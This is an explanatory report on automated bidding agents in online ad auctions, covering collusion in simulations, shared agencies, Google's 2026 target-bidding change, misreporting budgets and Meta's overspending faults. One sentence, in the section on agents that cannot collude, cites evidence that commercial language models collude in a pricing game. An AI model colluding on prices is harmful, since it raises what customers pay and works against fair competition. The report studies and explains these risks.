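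Bichler and colleagues then paired Q-learning agents with agents that used other algorithms. Against Exp3, which picks bids at random but gives more weight to those that have earned more, the Q-learning agent also reached competitive bids, though it took longer than two Exp3 agents did. Most other pairings also reached competitive bids, but some of the Q-learning agents did not when paired with UCB1, which favors bids it has rarely tried, or ε-greedy, which usually repeats the bid with the best average result. Two UCB1 agents also kept prices low together.

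Bichler and colleagues argue that if collusion is rare in such a stable simulation, it is unlikely in a market where supply and demand keep changing. The argument is fairly convincing for the open exchange, where rival firms write their own software. It is less convincing for a closed platform that gives many advertisers the same algorithm with the same settings, because identical agents produced the low bids.

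### Low prices without collusion

Revenue in first-price auctions can also be low because of the agents' goal. Bichler and colleagues model agents that maximize return on investment, which is profit divided by the price paid. For an impression worth 1, paying 0.50 gives a return of 100% and paying 0.25 gives 300%. An agent with this goal will therefore risk losing more auctions to get a lower price.

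Suppose there are two bidders, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the reserve price is 0.05. Bichler and colleagues' formulas imply that in a first-price equilibrium, a profit-seeking bidder with a value of 1 bids about 0.50. If both bidders maximize return on investment instead, a bidder with that value bids about 0.25. In a second-price auction, it would bid its full value with either goal. The low first-price bids involve no collusion, because each agent is doing the best it can on its own. In one of their calculations, moving from second-price to first-price auctions cut revenue by 30% with only one of the two agents maximizing return on investment.

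Under an RoS constraint, by contrast, agents with a single multiplier end up bidding their full values in first-price auctions. Revenue predictions therefore depend heavily on the agents' goals, which the firms that run them keep confidential.

### Agents that cannot collude

Simulations can test only one set of algorithms at a time. Nisan and Zerah prove a more general result about markets where two sellers compete on price, like those Calvano and colleagues simulated.

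The result covers what Nisan and Zerah call domination-avoiding agents, which learn to stop taking actions that have almost always been worse than some alternative. An action a is δ-dominated if some alternative a′ did better than a in at least a share 1 − δ of the rounds so far. An agent is domination-avoiding if, for any share ε above zero, there is some δ above zero such that the agent eventually plays δ-dominated actions in at most a share ε of rounds. For example, if $9 would have earned more than $10 in virtually every round so far, the agent must almost entirely stop charging $10.

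When two such agents compete, they gradually stop charging high prices. If some lower price earns more than $10 whatever the rival charges, both agents eventually abandon $10. Once neither charges $10, a lower price may earn more than the next-highest one against every price the rival still uses, in which case the agents abandon that one too. They abandon prices that are too low in a similar way. Nisan and Zerah prove that with two similar sellers, only prices within two steps of the competitive price remain. If the competitive price is $5 and sellers can change prices in steps of 10 cents, they end up charging between $4.80 and $5.20 nearly all the time.

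Many standard algorithms are domination-avoiding, including multiplicative weights, which chooses actions at random but shifts probability toward those that would have earned more. Versions that remember a limited number of past situations are also domination-avoiding, so memory alone is not enough for collusion.

Low regret alone does not rule out collusion. Nisan and Zerah prove that some low-regret agents can sustain arbitrarily high prices in a market where customers must buy from one of two sellers.

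The theorem doesn't cover the Q-learning agents in Calvano and colleagues' study, because they look ahead. Such an agent can learn that a price cut today will start a price war tomorrow, so it keeps charging the high price even though a lower one would have earned more in almost every round. A domination-avoiding agent can't give up profit now for more profit later. Nisan and Zerah consider this the main limitation of their result, because sufficiently clever agents will look ahead. They also point to evidence that commercial language models collude in the same pricing game.

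The guarantee of competitive prices applies to sellers and does not carry over to ad auctions. The step-by-step elimination works in any game with a finite number of actions, but it cannot eliminate any bid in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auction. To eliminate a bid of 0.30, some other bid would have to earn more against every possible rival bid. Only a bid of 0.95 earns anything against a rival bid of 0.95, but against a rival bid of 0.05 it earns just 0.05, while a bid of 0.30 earns 0.70. The same reasoning applies to every other bid. The explanation based on foresight doesn't carry over neatly either, because the auction's agents have no memory with which to anticipate a price war.

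### Low-regret agents in auctions

Simulations in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) reverse the ranking found with Q-learning. Two agents that used multiplicative weights and valued the item at 1 and 0.5 competed in second-price auctions. The agent with the higher value soon won every auction, but it paid only about 0.27 on average, compared with the 0.5 it would have paid under truthful bidding.

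The price is low because the weaker agent stops learning. Once its rival always bids above 0.5, the weaker agent loses with any bid up to its value of 0.5. No bid in that range looks better than another, so its bids stay spread out between 0 and 0.5. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the price ends up below the weaker agent's value whenever two such agents have different values.

This gives advertisers a reason to mislead their own agents. Suppose an advertiser values the item at 0.4 and its rival values it at 0.5. The advertiser loses if it tells its agent the truth, but if it claims a value of 1, its agent wins nearly every auction at an average price of about 0.27, so the advertiser profits.

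In first-price auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan study mean-based agents, which rarely choose bids that have done poorly on average. Agents that use multiplicative weights with a constant learning rate are one example. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if the bids of two mean-based agents settle into a stable pattern, the agent with the higher value wins almost every time and pays about the other agent's value. Advertisers then have nothing to gain by misleading their agents. The proof doesn't show that the bids will settle, but they did in simulations with multiplicative weights.

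The result does not extend to all low-regret agents. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example in which two agents both value an item at 1 and always bid the same amount as each other. They bid 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often, so the average price is about 0.46, less than half the competitive price, and each agent earns about 0.271 per auction. Either agent could have earned at most 0.27 by switching to a single fixed bid, so neither has any regret.

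Two agents could follow such a pattern if their designers gave both the same schedule of bids and told each to abandon it if the other deviated. That would be closer to an agreement than to something the agents learned themselves.

The seller can also earn less when advertisers mislead the agents that bid for them in auctions for ranked ad positions. Kolumbus and Nisan analyze a first-price auction for two positions, one of which gets twice as many clicks as the other. When two advertisers with equal values reported those values truthfully to their agents, the seller received 31% of the total value, close to the 33% it would get in equilibrium. When the advertisers chose their reports strategically, the seller's share fell to 11%.

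### One agency for rival advertisers

Advertisers' bids can also be coordinated because the same intermediary bids for several of them. *From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2019) gives the example of a second-price auction with bids of 4, 3 and 1. If each advertiser has its own intermediary, the highest bidder wins and pays 3. If the top two share an intermediary, it can withhold the bid of 3 or lower it below 1, so the same advertiser wins but pays only 1.

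An intermediary can also split the market by keyword. Three rival brands might all do better if each advertised only on searches for its own name, but each is tempted to bid on the others' names too. An intermediary that bids for all three can stop placing those bids.

*Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) shows that the effects can spread to advertisers outside the agency. It models a search auction in which each advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser ranked just below it for each click. In one example, five advertisers value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and four ad positions get 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. If all five bid independently, the seller earns 96.

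Now suppose an agency represents the advertisers with values of 5 and 3, and it lowers its lower-value client's bid from 2.3 to 1.8. The independent advertiser in second place pays that bid for each of its 10 clicks, so it saves 5. Second place is now more profitable, so the independent advertiser lowers its own bid for first place from 3.15 to 2.9. The agency's top client pays that bid for each of its 20 clicks, so it also saves 5, and the seller's revenue falls to 86.

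The platform would have trouble spotting this from the bids, because they look like bids from independent advertisers, one of whom has a lower value. If the agency doesn't worry about detection, it can lower its second client's bid further, and revenue falls to 82. If it represents everyone except the advertiser with a value of 3, revenue falls to 60 even when its bids look independent.

The clients don't have to ask for collusion, because the agency in the model maximizes their total profit while making sure that no client would be better off leaving. Competition between two agencies restores part of the lost revenue under one division of the four clients, but another division leaves no stable set of bids, and Decarolis and colleagues expect cycles like those on Overture.

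The clients in that model seek profit, but agents that maximize value under an RoS constraint can also gain from coordination. *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a group of such agents in second-price auctions. In each auction, the member with the highest value bids and the others bid zero. Members no longer drive up one another's prices, and the savings let them buy more impressions elsewhere.

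Guan and colleagues prove that if the agents adjust their bids using mirror descent, the group's total value in the long run is at least as high as with independent bidding. Each member also stays closer to its return target, provided the group's two highest values are usually competitive with the best outside bid. Four members are enough to meet this condition if all values and the outside bid are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. These results assume that members have similar values. If their values differ more systematically, the group can still gain under somewhat stronger conditions, but some members may lose.

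A DSP does something similar whenever it enters only one of its clients in an exchange's auction. In a second-price auction, leaving out the other clients can directly lower the winner's price. In a first-price auction, the winner saves only if the DSP also responds to the reduced competition by lowering its bid.

### Evidence from Google search auctions

Decarolis and Rovigatti measured the effect of shared intermediaries using data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions from 2014 to 2017. Intermediaries placed about three-quarters of the ads in the data. Most intermediaries belonged to one of seven large agency networks, and the four largest networks accounted for about 70% of search volume.

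Simply comparing keywords could be misleading, because a sudden rise in a keyword's popularity might change both its price and which agencies bid on it. Decarolis and Rovigatti therefore looked at 21 acquisitions and two sales of agencies, which changed how many advertisers in each market shared a network. Each deal covered many markets, so events in any single market were unlikely to have caused it.

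Google's revenue fell by an estimated 11.3% when an agency merger raised concentration by the average amount. The price per click fell, but the number of keywords and searches did not fall similarly. This fits the theory that agencies coordinate bids, though Decarolis and Rovigatti say that stronger bargaining power and splitting keywords between clients may also have contributed.

The estimate covers only the short run. Decarolis and Rovigatti suggest that Google may have responded later by changing reserve prices and offering fewer ad positions. The American Economic Association reports that some platforms were also considering giving advertisers bidding tools that would bypass intermediaries. Decarolis warned that this could help platforms protect their monopoly power.

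According to Decarolis and Rovigatti, shared bidding is usually legal in the United States and the European Union because each intermediary decides on its own how to bid for its clients. It could become illegal if advertisers agreed to use the same intermediary to coordinate prices.

### Has tacit collusion appeared in a live ad auction?

None of these studies shows learning agents tacitly colluding in a live ad auction. The simulations show that it can happen, but mostly with two agents that value every item the same and have no budgets or return targets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that collusion is harder to sustain with more firms, both in theory and in laboratory experiments.

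Researchers can't tell from bids alone whether agents are colluding, because they don't know what the impressions are worth to the bidders. A low bid could result from collusion, a low value for the impression, or a goal of maximizing return on investment. Kolumbus and Nisan cite two studies of large ad auction data sets in which bids were largely consistent with low-regret learning, but such learning is compatible with both competitive and collusive prices.

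The evidence for coordination through shared agencies is much stronger, because prices fell after the mergers changed which agencies bid for which advertisers. But an agency can coordinate its clients' bids deliberately, so the lower prices don't show that independent agents learned to cooperate.

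## What happens when the platform also writes the bidders?

An agency that bids for rival advertisers can hold prices down at the platform's expense. On a closed platform, the company that runs the auction also supplies the bidding agents and earns what they pay, so it has an incentive to keep prices up. If an agent with a target cost of $10 per sale can get sales for $5, the advertiser would like to keep the difference, but the platform may earn more if the agent spends it.

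Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on an agent whose interests differ from its own and whose work is hard to check. In *Google’s Bidding Change Proves Agentic Advertising Has An Agency Problem*, Poulain argues that ad platforms fit this description because they write the rules, sell the ad space and measure the results. Poulain works for an ad agency, and agencies stand to lose business if advertisers hand everything to the platforms.

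Having the platform write the bidders also has advantages. A platform has better data than an outside bidder and can coordinate the controllers that keep an agent to its budget and target. Buying ads is simpler, since a small shop only has to enter a budget and a goal.

*Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2023) gives some theoretical support for such simple instructions. In its model, advertisers choose budgets and maximum bids in their own interest, and the platform's agents then compete in first-price auctions, each using one multiplier. In any equilibrium where no advertiser randomizes, liquid welfare is at least half the maximum. With randomized choices or private information, it is at least a quarter on average. These guarantees hold even when advertisers' real preferences are more complicated than the instructions can express.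 But the model assumes that the agents follow their instructions faithfully, so it leaves out the platform's conflict of interest.

### Google's change of August 17, 2026

In June 2026, Google announced a change to its agents for campaigns that have a target CPA or target ROAS but too little budget to buy everything available at that target. According to PPC Land's *Google today forces overperforming CPAs up across 5 campaign types* (2026), the change covered search, shopping and travel ads and two formats that run across several Google services. Hotel and display campaigns already worked the new way. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27* that the rollout began on August 17 and finished worldwide on August 27.

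Before this change, Google's agents lowered their bids to make a tight budget last. Lower bids win the cheaper conversions, so many of these campaigns did better than their targets. The agents now bid toward the target even when the budget is tight. The example in Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* is a campaign with a $10 target that has been paying $5 per conversion and will now move closer to $10. At $10 each, a budget of $1,000 a day would buy 100 conversions instead of the previous 200.

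An agent could end up paying twice as much per conversion as it needs to. Suppose 200 conversions are available each day at $5 and another 200 at $15. Buying all 400 costs $4,000, or $10 on average, which exactly meets the target. With only $1,000, an agent that lowers its bids buys the 200 $5 conversions. An agent that bids as if it had the full $4,000 wins both kinds until the money runs out, so it gets about 50 of each, at an average of $10.

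| Daily budget | Agent that lowers its bids | Agent that bids toward the target |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 200 conversions at $5.00 | 100 conversions at $10.00 |
| $2,000 | 267 conversions at $7.50 | 200 conversions at $10.00 |
| $4,000 | 400 conversions at $10.00 | 400 conversions at $10.00 |

Google's help pages don't explain how its agents choose among auctions, so the table illustrates the principle, not their exact method. In this market, the agent that lowers its bids wins more at every budget below $4,000 while staying within both limits. It solves the standard bidding problem, which treats the target as a limit on average cost, while the other agent tries to reach the target.

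### Google's reasons and the critics' reply

The table also shows what Google wanted to fix. When the first agent's budget doubles from $1,000 to $2,000, its average cost rises from $5 to $7.50 because each extra conversion costs $15. The second agent buys twice as many conversions at the same average cost. Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* calls the old behavior confusing and says it made results unpredictable when advertisers changed their budgets. Search Engine Journal's *Google Clarifies Smart Bidding Update After Advertiser Concerns* (2026) gives a more extreme example from Aaron Levy. A campaign with a $12 target might be paying $8 per conversion, but the cost could jump to $16 if the advertiser doubled the budget.

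Google also says that its auctions work as before, that the agents still respect daily and monthly budget limits, and that it will not change anyone's target or budget. Even if all of this is true, the campaign in the example could still get half as many conversions for its money.

Kirk Williams, a critic quoted in Search Engine Journal, asked whether Google was building its system to "choose to be dumber when limited by budget". Others had deliberately used small budgets to keep their costs down. Mike Ryan of Smarter Ecommerce (smec), which manages Google ads for retailers, replied that the old agents had been too cautious and had passed up riskier auctions that would still have met the target. Rijo (2026) sides with the critics in *Google optimises its own revenue. Advertisers have to optimise theirs*. Poulain grants that Google was open about the change, but argues that the change turned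 the target into a price the advertiser has agreed to pay.

Advertisers could avoid the change by entering a new target. Google says an advertiser who enters a target of $5 should keep paying about $5, and it built a tool to suggest new targets. But the advertiser now has to find the right number and revise it as prices move, whereas the old agents adjusted automatically by lowering their bids. An advertiser can also switch to a strategy that seeks the most conversions for the budget, but that strategy has no target to hold down costs if the budget grows.

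Another option is to spend more. Ginny Marvin, who speaks for Google to advertisers, denied that this was the company's advice and said that campaigns already short of budget would not spend more because of the change. Still, Google recommends setting a budget above what a campaign normally spends. The change also makes a larger budget more attractive. In the table, the second $1,000 buys 67 conversions under the old approach and 100 under the new one.

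### What happened to prices

The earliest figures come from *Google Changed the Rules on tCPA and tROAS* (2026), by the agency Amsive. It compares data from dozens of advertisers for August 17–23 with the average of the previous three weeks. In search campaigns, the cost per click rose 4% and the share of clicks that led to a conversion fell 15%, so the cost per conversion rose 21%. Budget-limited campaigns paid more per click and got fewer clicks. Campaigns without that limit got more clicks at a lower price, but those clicks converted less often.

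These numbers probably make the change look worse than it was. Amsive published them on August 28, when some conversions from that week's clicks would not yet have come in. Conversions from earlier weeks had had more time to arrive. The rollout was also still under way, and Amsive warns that the bidding change may not have caused all the difference.

Later data from smec measure the effect on targets more directly. *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes an October podcast in which Ryan and a colleague presented them. The median budget-limited campaign had been beating its ROAS target by about 20%, but within three weeks it was roughly matching the target. Its revenue per dollar of advertising therefore fell by about a sixth, a substantial loss but much smaller than the halving in Google's example. At one British homeware retailer,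 the cost per click rose from about 17p to 27p in a week. Ryan and his colleague concluded that Google had diagnosed a real problem and done what it promised, but much faster than it had led advertisers to expect.

These data cover only the campaigns smec can see, and other changes overlapped with this one. From September 1, for example, Google moved some search campaigns to a system that can match ads to a wider range of searches.

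Google's overall results can't settle the matter. Clicks on Google's ads rose 8% in the third quarter and the cost per click rose 4% (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026). Search revenue grew 12% to $63.35 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). But less than half of the quarter came after August 17, and the totals don't separate budget-limited campaigns from the rest.

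### When many agents change at once

No public data show how the changed agents affected one another, so what follows is inference. In the market shown in the table, the campaign with a $1,000 budget still pays Google $1,000 after the change, but it gets 100 conversions instead of 200, because it gives up 150 cheap ones and takes 50 expensive ones from its rivals. Some of those rivals have money to spare. If their agents pick up the cheap conversions, their average cost falls below target, so they raise their multipliers and buy more until the average returns to the target. Google's revenue can therefore rise even if no budget-limited campaign spends more.

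Early data from smec fit this account. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Data On Google Ads August 17 Bidding Update* that Ryan found clicks were getting more expensive for budget-limited campaigns, while many cheap clicks had become available to the others. Google had said that campaigns with enough budget would not change their behavior, but the prices they faced changed even if their bidding rules stayed the same.

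According to the smec podcast, some advertisers then raised their ROAS targets even though their campaigns were not short of budget. A higher target makes an agent bid less. Others presumably lowered their CPA targets or added money. Each adjustment changes what rivals pay, and many came within a few weeks of one another. On the open exchange, a new bidding rule at one DSP directly changes only the bids of that DSP's clients, whereas Google's new rule reached all the affected campaigns in ten days. The usual regret guarantees for a single agent assume that market conditions are statistically stable, and a change on this scale breaks that assumption for many agents at once.

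The smec figures show no sign of a lasting cycle, since the median campaign moved to its target within three weeks. But a median can stay steady while individual campaigns swing, and only Google can see all the campaigns' multipliers.

### The retreat of price limits

A target limits only the average cost, so an advertiser who wants to cap the price of every click needs a maximum bid. Platforms are making that option harder to find. According to PPC Land (2026), Microsoft set October 1, 2026 as the date from which new campaigns could no longer have a maximum cost per click if they used automated strategies that seek the most clicks, the most conversions or the highest total conversion value. Existing campaigns keep the limit, as do groups of campaigns that share one bidding strategy.

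Microsoft said it wanted to simplify bidding. Navah Hopkins, who represents its ad business to advertisers, added that a maximum bid can make spending uneven and override the goal an advertiser has set. She also said advertisers who set explicit targets get better results than those who rely on older controls. The reported difference may partly reflect which advertisers use each method.

A maximum bid is most useful when the agent's predictions are wrong. If a model predicts twice the true chance of a sale, the agent may bid 20 cents for a click worth 10 cents. A limit of 12 cents would reduce the most it could overpay from 10 cents to 2. But the same limit would also stop the agent from bidding 20 cents for a click that really was worth that much, which is Microsoft's point about overriding the goal.

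PPC Land reports that OpenAI has made automated bidding the default for eligible new ad groups in ChatGPT. The preselected strategy sets bids to get as many clicks or conversions as it can. OpenAI says it does not guarantee any particular cost per click or per sale. Advertisers can still choose a manual maximum bid, but they have to do so for each new ad group because there is no account-wide setting.

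Feng and colleagues find that, in their model, budgets matter much more than maximum bids to the market as a whole. Their guarantees still hold if advertisers can set only a budget. If advertisers can set only a maximum bid, the best possible liquid welfare can exceed the actual amount by a factor proportional to the number of advertisers. Bidding aggressively is too risky without a budget to protect against unexpectedly high spending. These results concern total value in first-price auctions, and an individual advertiser who can set only a budget can still lose money on overpriced clicks.

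### When it pays to mislead one's own agent

If an agent takes its instructions literally, an advertiser may do better by giving it false ones. In *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2024) find that this can happen in second-price auctions. An advertiser that wants as much value as possible within a budget or a target CPA can sometimes gain by reporting a different limit from its real one.

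Their example has two advertisers and four impressions, shown here with values in dollars.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 | 2.10 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

Advertiser 1 has a budget of $20 and advertiser 2 has $49. If both report truthfully, their agents can reach an equilibrium with multipliers of 0.7 and 0.91. Advertiser 1 then wins A and B and pays its rival's bids for them, $0.91 and $18.20. It gets $42.10 of value for $19.11. It can't afford C, which would cost another $22.75.

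Now suppose advertiser 1 reports a budget of only $10. The old equilibrium is impossible because A and B would cost almost twice that. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that only one division of the impressions remains possible. Advertiser 1's multiplier rises to 1 and its rival's falls to about 0.22, so advertiser 1 wins A, B and C for exactly $10. Advertiser 2 wins D for $20 and can't add C because both would cost $50, a dollar over its budget. By reporting half its budget, advertiser 1 has raised the value it receives to $72.10 and cut its payment almost in half.

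The same division is possible if advertiser 1 reports truthfully, for example with multipliers of 1 and 0.4. But the agents could then end up in either equilibrium, while the false report rules out the worse one. To plan this, the advertiser would need to know its rival's values and budget. In practice, it might discover the effect by trying different budgets.

Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that advertisers can also gain from false reports in first-price auctions if their agents choose each bid separately. If every agent must use a single multiplier, misreporting a budget or target no longer helps, though an advertiser might still gain by splitting one campaign into several with different limits. The incentive to misreport weakens when the two advertisers value the same impressions highly, because competition is strong everywhere.

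Advertisers can sometimes gain by reporting a higher number to their agents. In Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price example, the weaker advertiser gained by overstating the item's value. Advertisers who seek profit have a different reason to report low budgets. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with two advertisers who share a supply of identical impressions in proportion to their budgets. If one enters $1, the other needs $9 to get 90% of the impressions and $99 to get 99%. Even an advertiser with $99 would rarely want to spend the extra $90 to gain 9 percentage points.

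Google's August change gave advertisers a simpler reason to misreport. An advertiser might be willing to pay $10 per sale but have only $1,000 a day to spend. Under the old system, it could enter $10 and let the agent look for cheaper sales. Now it does better to enter $5, in line with Google's advice to advertisers who want to keep their recent results. As more advertisers do this, their stated targets will become a less accurate measure of what a sale is worth to them.

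Advertisers may also worry about how the auctioneer will use the information they provide. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Mehta and Perlroth on profit-seeking advertisers. Such an advertiser may gain by giving its agent a target instead of its real goal if it suspects the auctioneer will change the rules afterward.

### Algorithms on the auctioneer's side

US lawsuits against Google give some grounds for that suspicion. Google says that its August change did not alter the auction, but a platform can adjust the auction as well as the agents. In August 2024, a federal judge in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search and found that it had profitably raised the price of text ads by adjusting its auction. One adjustment raised the price the winner had to pay by strengthening the runner-up's position.

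Other lawsuits concern Google's ad exchange, AdX, in the years when it still held second-price auctions. Texas and other states describe a program called reserve price optimization, which set a reserve price for each buyer based on that buyer's past bids. A buyer that regularly bids $6 CPM might get a reserve of $5.50 and pay that amount even when the next-highest bid is $4. The publisher earns more, and the buyer loses most of the benefit of the second-price rule. The buyer also loses its reason to bid truthfully, since a high bid can raise its reserve in later auctions. The states allege that Google at first kept the program secret from buyers.

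Project Bernanke, which Google started in 2013, changed advertisers' bids. Google's buying tool for smaller advertisers often sent two of its clients' bids to AdX for the same impression. If these were $6 and $4, and the best outside bid was $3, the publisher should have received $4, before fees. As the states describe the program, Google lowered the second bid so that the publisher received only $3, still charged the winning advertiser about $4 and put the difference in a pool. It used the pool to raise clients' bids in auctions they would otherwise have lost. A client that bid $5 could beat an outside buyer that bid $5.50, with the pool covering the extra 50 cents.

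Google lowered the second bid, as an agency can when it represents the top two bidders, but it used the savings to win more auctions for its own clients. Outside buyers could lose impressions for which they had offered the most. Publishers received less in some auctions and more in others. Google denies that either program was unlawful.

In April 2025, in the federal government's case over this business, United States v. Google, Judge Brinkema found that Google had unlawfully tied AdX to its publisher software and illegally monopolized the markets for both kinds of product. Her findings centered on the tie and on Google's rules for publishers, rather than on reserve price optimization or Project Bernanke. One of the rules stopped publishers from setting higher reserve prices for Google's exchange than for its rivals. She rejected the claim that Google had also monopolized a market for tools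 that advertisers use to buy display ads, because the government had not proved that such a separate market existed.

The judge declined to break up Google's ad technology business in September 2026, but she imposed conduct rules, one of which says Google's main buying tool can steer bids toward AdX only when this serves advertisers' return goals. The case concerned display ads on the open web, so the order doesn't govern how Google's agents bid on Google Search. The rule's effect may depend on how Google and the court interpret a return goal. If an advertiser has a target of $10 per sale, an agent that pays $9 through AdX has met it, even if the same sale was available for $5 on another exchange.

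## What has gone wrong in live ad markets?

Platforms sometimes accidentally change how their agents bid. The costliest known case began early on April 23, 2023, when Meta's agents spent advertisers' money at prices the advertisers had ruled out. Such failures are the best available real-world evidence of what happens when many agents malfunction at once, although the companies have published very little about the causes.

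### Meta's lost cost caps

Many advertisers on Meta set both a daily budget and a cost cap, which limits what the agent may pay per conversion. According to AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta’s Overspending Glitch*, the daily budget can be 10 to 20 times what an advertiser expects to spend. The high budget lets ads keep running when demand jumps, for example after a celebrity praises a company's pillowcases on television. On an ordinary day, few buyers are available at a cost cap of, for instance, $20.80 per sale, so the campaign spends far less than its budget.

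That Sunday, the cost caps stopped working. Four advertisers told AdExchanger that Meta's sales representatives had at least partly blamed a fault in an optional product called web-to-app optimization. It belonged to a suite of machine-learning tools that give Meta more control over targeting and bidding, and Meta had promoted it heavily. Without the caps, agents could spend an entire daily budget regardless of ad prices.

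AdExchanger's *Meta Has Lost The Pulse Of Its Customer Base* reports that Meta mainly charged more for each impression instead of showing many more ads. It raised prices even for nearly worthless impressions in phone apps at 4 a.m. One advertiser had a daily budget of $50,000 but usually spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday. At 9 a.m. one Sunday, he found that the account had spent $60,000 that morning and brought almost no visits to the company's site.

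AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug?* puts the overspending between roughly 2 a.m. and 8 a.m. Eastern time. Meta told a group of advertisers that it started later, at 4 a.m. Eastern, according to Search Engine Land's *A catastrophic Meta bug caused overspending, higher-than-average CPA’s*. During the day, Meta shut down its Audience Network, which places ads in other companies' apps. Silicon Republic reports that Meta marked the problem as resolved on its status page after midnight, nearly 16 hours after detecting it.

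Meta and its advertisers disagreed about whether this was overspending. Meta's rules at the time let a campaign exceed its daily budget by up to 25%, and a spokesperson said in Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Ad System Went Nuts and Ripped Off Customers* that the company had no evidence of anyone going beyond that. The best-described cases fit this account. The $60,000 charge was 120% of the advertiser's daily budget. AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn’t) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error* describes a woman who sold homemade clothes and usually spent $50 to $150 on a Sunday. Her daily budget was $10,000, and Meta charged her $12,500, exactly 125% of it. Other advertisers reported spending two or even four times their daily budgets, which contradicts Meta's account unless they meant their normal daily spending.

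Advertisers who had relied on cost caps took little comfort from the 25% rule. AdExchanger points out that the budget limit's failure would hardly have mattered if the cost caps had held, because the agents would still have bought only sales worth the price.

In a brief public explanation, Meta blamed an automated system and described a "miscalibration" in campaigns aimed at certain sales objectives, which led to faster spending and more variable costs. Advertisers and Meta's sales staff gave a more specific account involving web-to-app optimization and cost caps.

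Estimates of the total overspend ranged from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. On May 2, Meta said that some accounts would receive compensation. Its representatives had told six agency executives to expect half to two-thirds of the day's spending back, probably as ad credits. Advertisers had to apply individually and document weeks of normal results. The clothes seller submitted a request without this documentation, and Meta rejected it within days. She borrowed money to cover the shortfall. The first refunds arrived on May 12, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*. The amounts varied, and Meta did not tell advertisers how it had calculated them.

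### How a shared fault can move the whole market

A single agent that loses its cap may not do much damage. Suppose 100,000 impressions are for sale in second-price auctions, and other bidders offer at most $2 per thousand impressions. An agent with no cap and $10,000 to spend could win every impression, but it would pay at most $200 because its rivals' bids set the price.

Now suppose two agents, each with $10,000 to spend, lose their caps. Each raises its bids to win more impressions, which raises the other's price. To spend the full $20,000 on 100,000 impressions, they would have to push the price to $200 CPM, a hundred times its usual level. Only their budgets now limit the price, and budgets set at 10 to 20 times normal spending let it rise a long way.

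Meta published no post-mortem, so whether this happened there can only be inferred. It would explain why prices rose so much more than the number of ads. But the fault could also have made each agent overestimate what an impression was worth, or raised the charges after the auctions ended. In a first-price auction, an agent can also overpay even when no rival bids high.

If the agents did bid one another up, the fault also affected advertisers whose cost caps still worked. Their agents would have lost impressions they normally won. Those advertisers would have had no overcharge to report and no claim to a refund.

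### Meta's later failures

Prices on Meta jumped again on February 14, 2024. The Verge's *Meta's 'set it and forget it' AI ad tools are misfiring* (2024) reports that RC Williams, co-founder of the marketing agency 1-800-D2C, was using Meta's automated Advantage Plus shopping campaigns for two clients. The campaigns spent about 75% of both clients' daily budgets in under two hours. The CPM (cost per thousand impressions), normally under $28, reached about $250, and the ads brought in almost no revenue.

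Max Langlois, who runs another agency, gives a similar account in Digiday's *Meta advertisers are adrift in adversity as bug-filled problems persist*. The average CPM rose from 15 to 150 for about an hour, while the ads reached roughly as many people as usual. Langlois's team had to rearrange budgets for 30 of its 37 advertisers. A Meta representative told him the cause was a server-side bug, which Meta fixed by the next day. A shared fault is very likely, because two named agencies reported prices rising about nine- or tenfold on the same date and Meta admitted a bug to both.

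Later complaints are harder to interpret. Williams said that Advantage Plus kept ignoring cost caps for weeks, and his agency stopped using it in early April. Marketing Brew's *‘It can crush our business’* (2024) reports two incidents at Obvi, a supplement brand. In March, hourly spending on three campaigns nearly quadrupled late in the day, putting the company $9,200 over budget. A few weeks later, a campaign that usually spent about $280 an hour spent $6,000 in one hour.

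Marketing Brew also counted at least a dozen disruptions on Meta's status page between late May and mid-September of that year, four of them major. Meta denied that bugs had become more common and said it had reduced the number of disruptions from the year before. Eric Seufer, an analyst and investor quoted by Digiday, suggested that marketing teams blame the platform when returns fall and ask for raises when returns improve. That is a fair reason to doubt complaints about poor results, but it doesn't explain why a CPM would rise tenfold for an hour.

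In late 2025, some advertisers on Meta reported that campaigns spent their full daily budget, and sometimes 150% of it or more, in the first hour of the day, often between 1 a.m. and 2 a.m. No money was left by the time customers were awake and shopping. These reports come from AdExchanger's *Meta’s Ad Platform Is Going Haywire In Time For The Holidays (Again)* (2025), which draws on interviews with ten anonymous advertisers.

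Three advertisers said campaigns that normally cost $30 to $60 per thousand impressions (CPM) were bringing in traffic at around $10, with few likely buyers. Agents bidding one another up would not explain those low prices. Meta said it had fixed a few technical bugs and saw no further worrying trends. Refunds were nearly impossible to get because the ads had appeared and Meta's looser rules on daily spending could allow even 150% of a daily budget.

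### Google's bidding faults

On December 2, 2021, a fault affected some Google campaigns that were set to reach a target return on ad spend (ROAS) or maximize total conversion value. One advertiser noticed abnormally high spending over three hours. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Spending Bug Again This Time Impacting tROAS* (2021), Google confirmed "spend fluctuations", said it had resolved the problem and promised any necessary credits. An earlier, similar fault raised click prices and spending in Google's shopping campaigns for a few hours on December 6, apparently in 2017. MediaPost's *Google Automation Hits Media Bidding Glitch, Plans To Reimburse Advertisers* reports that Google fixed it the same day.

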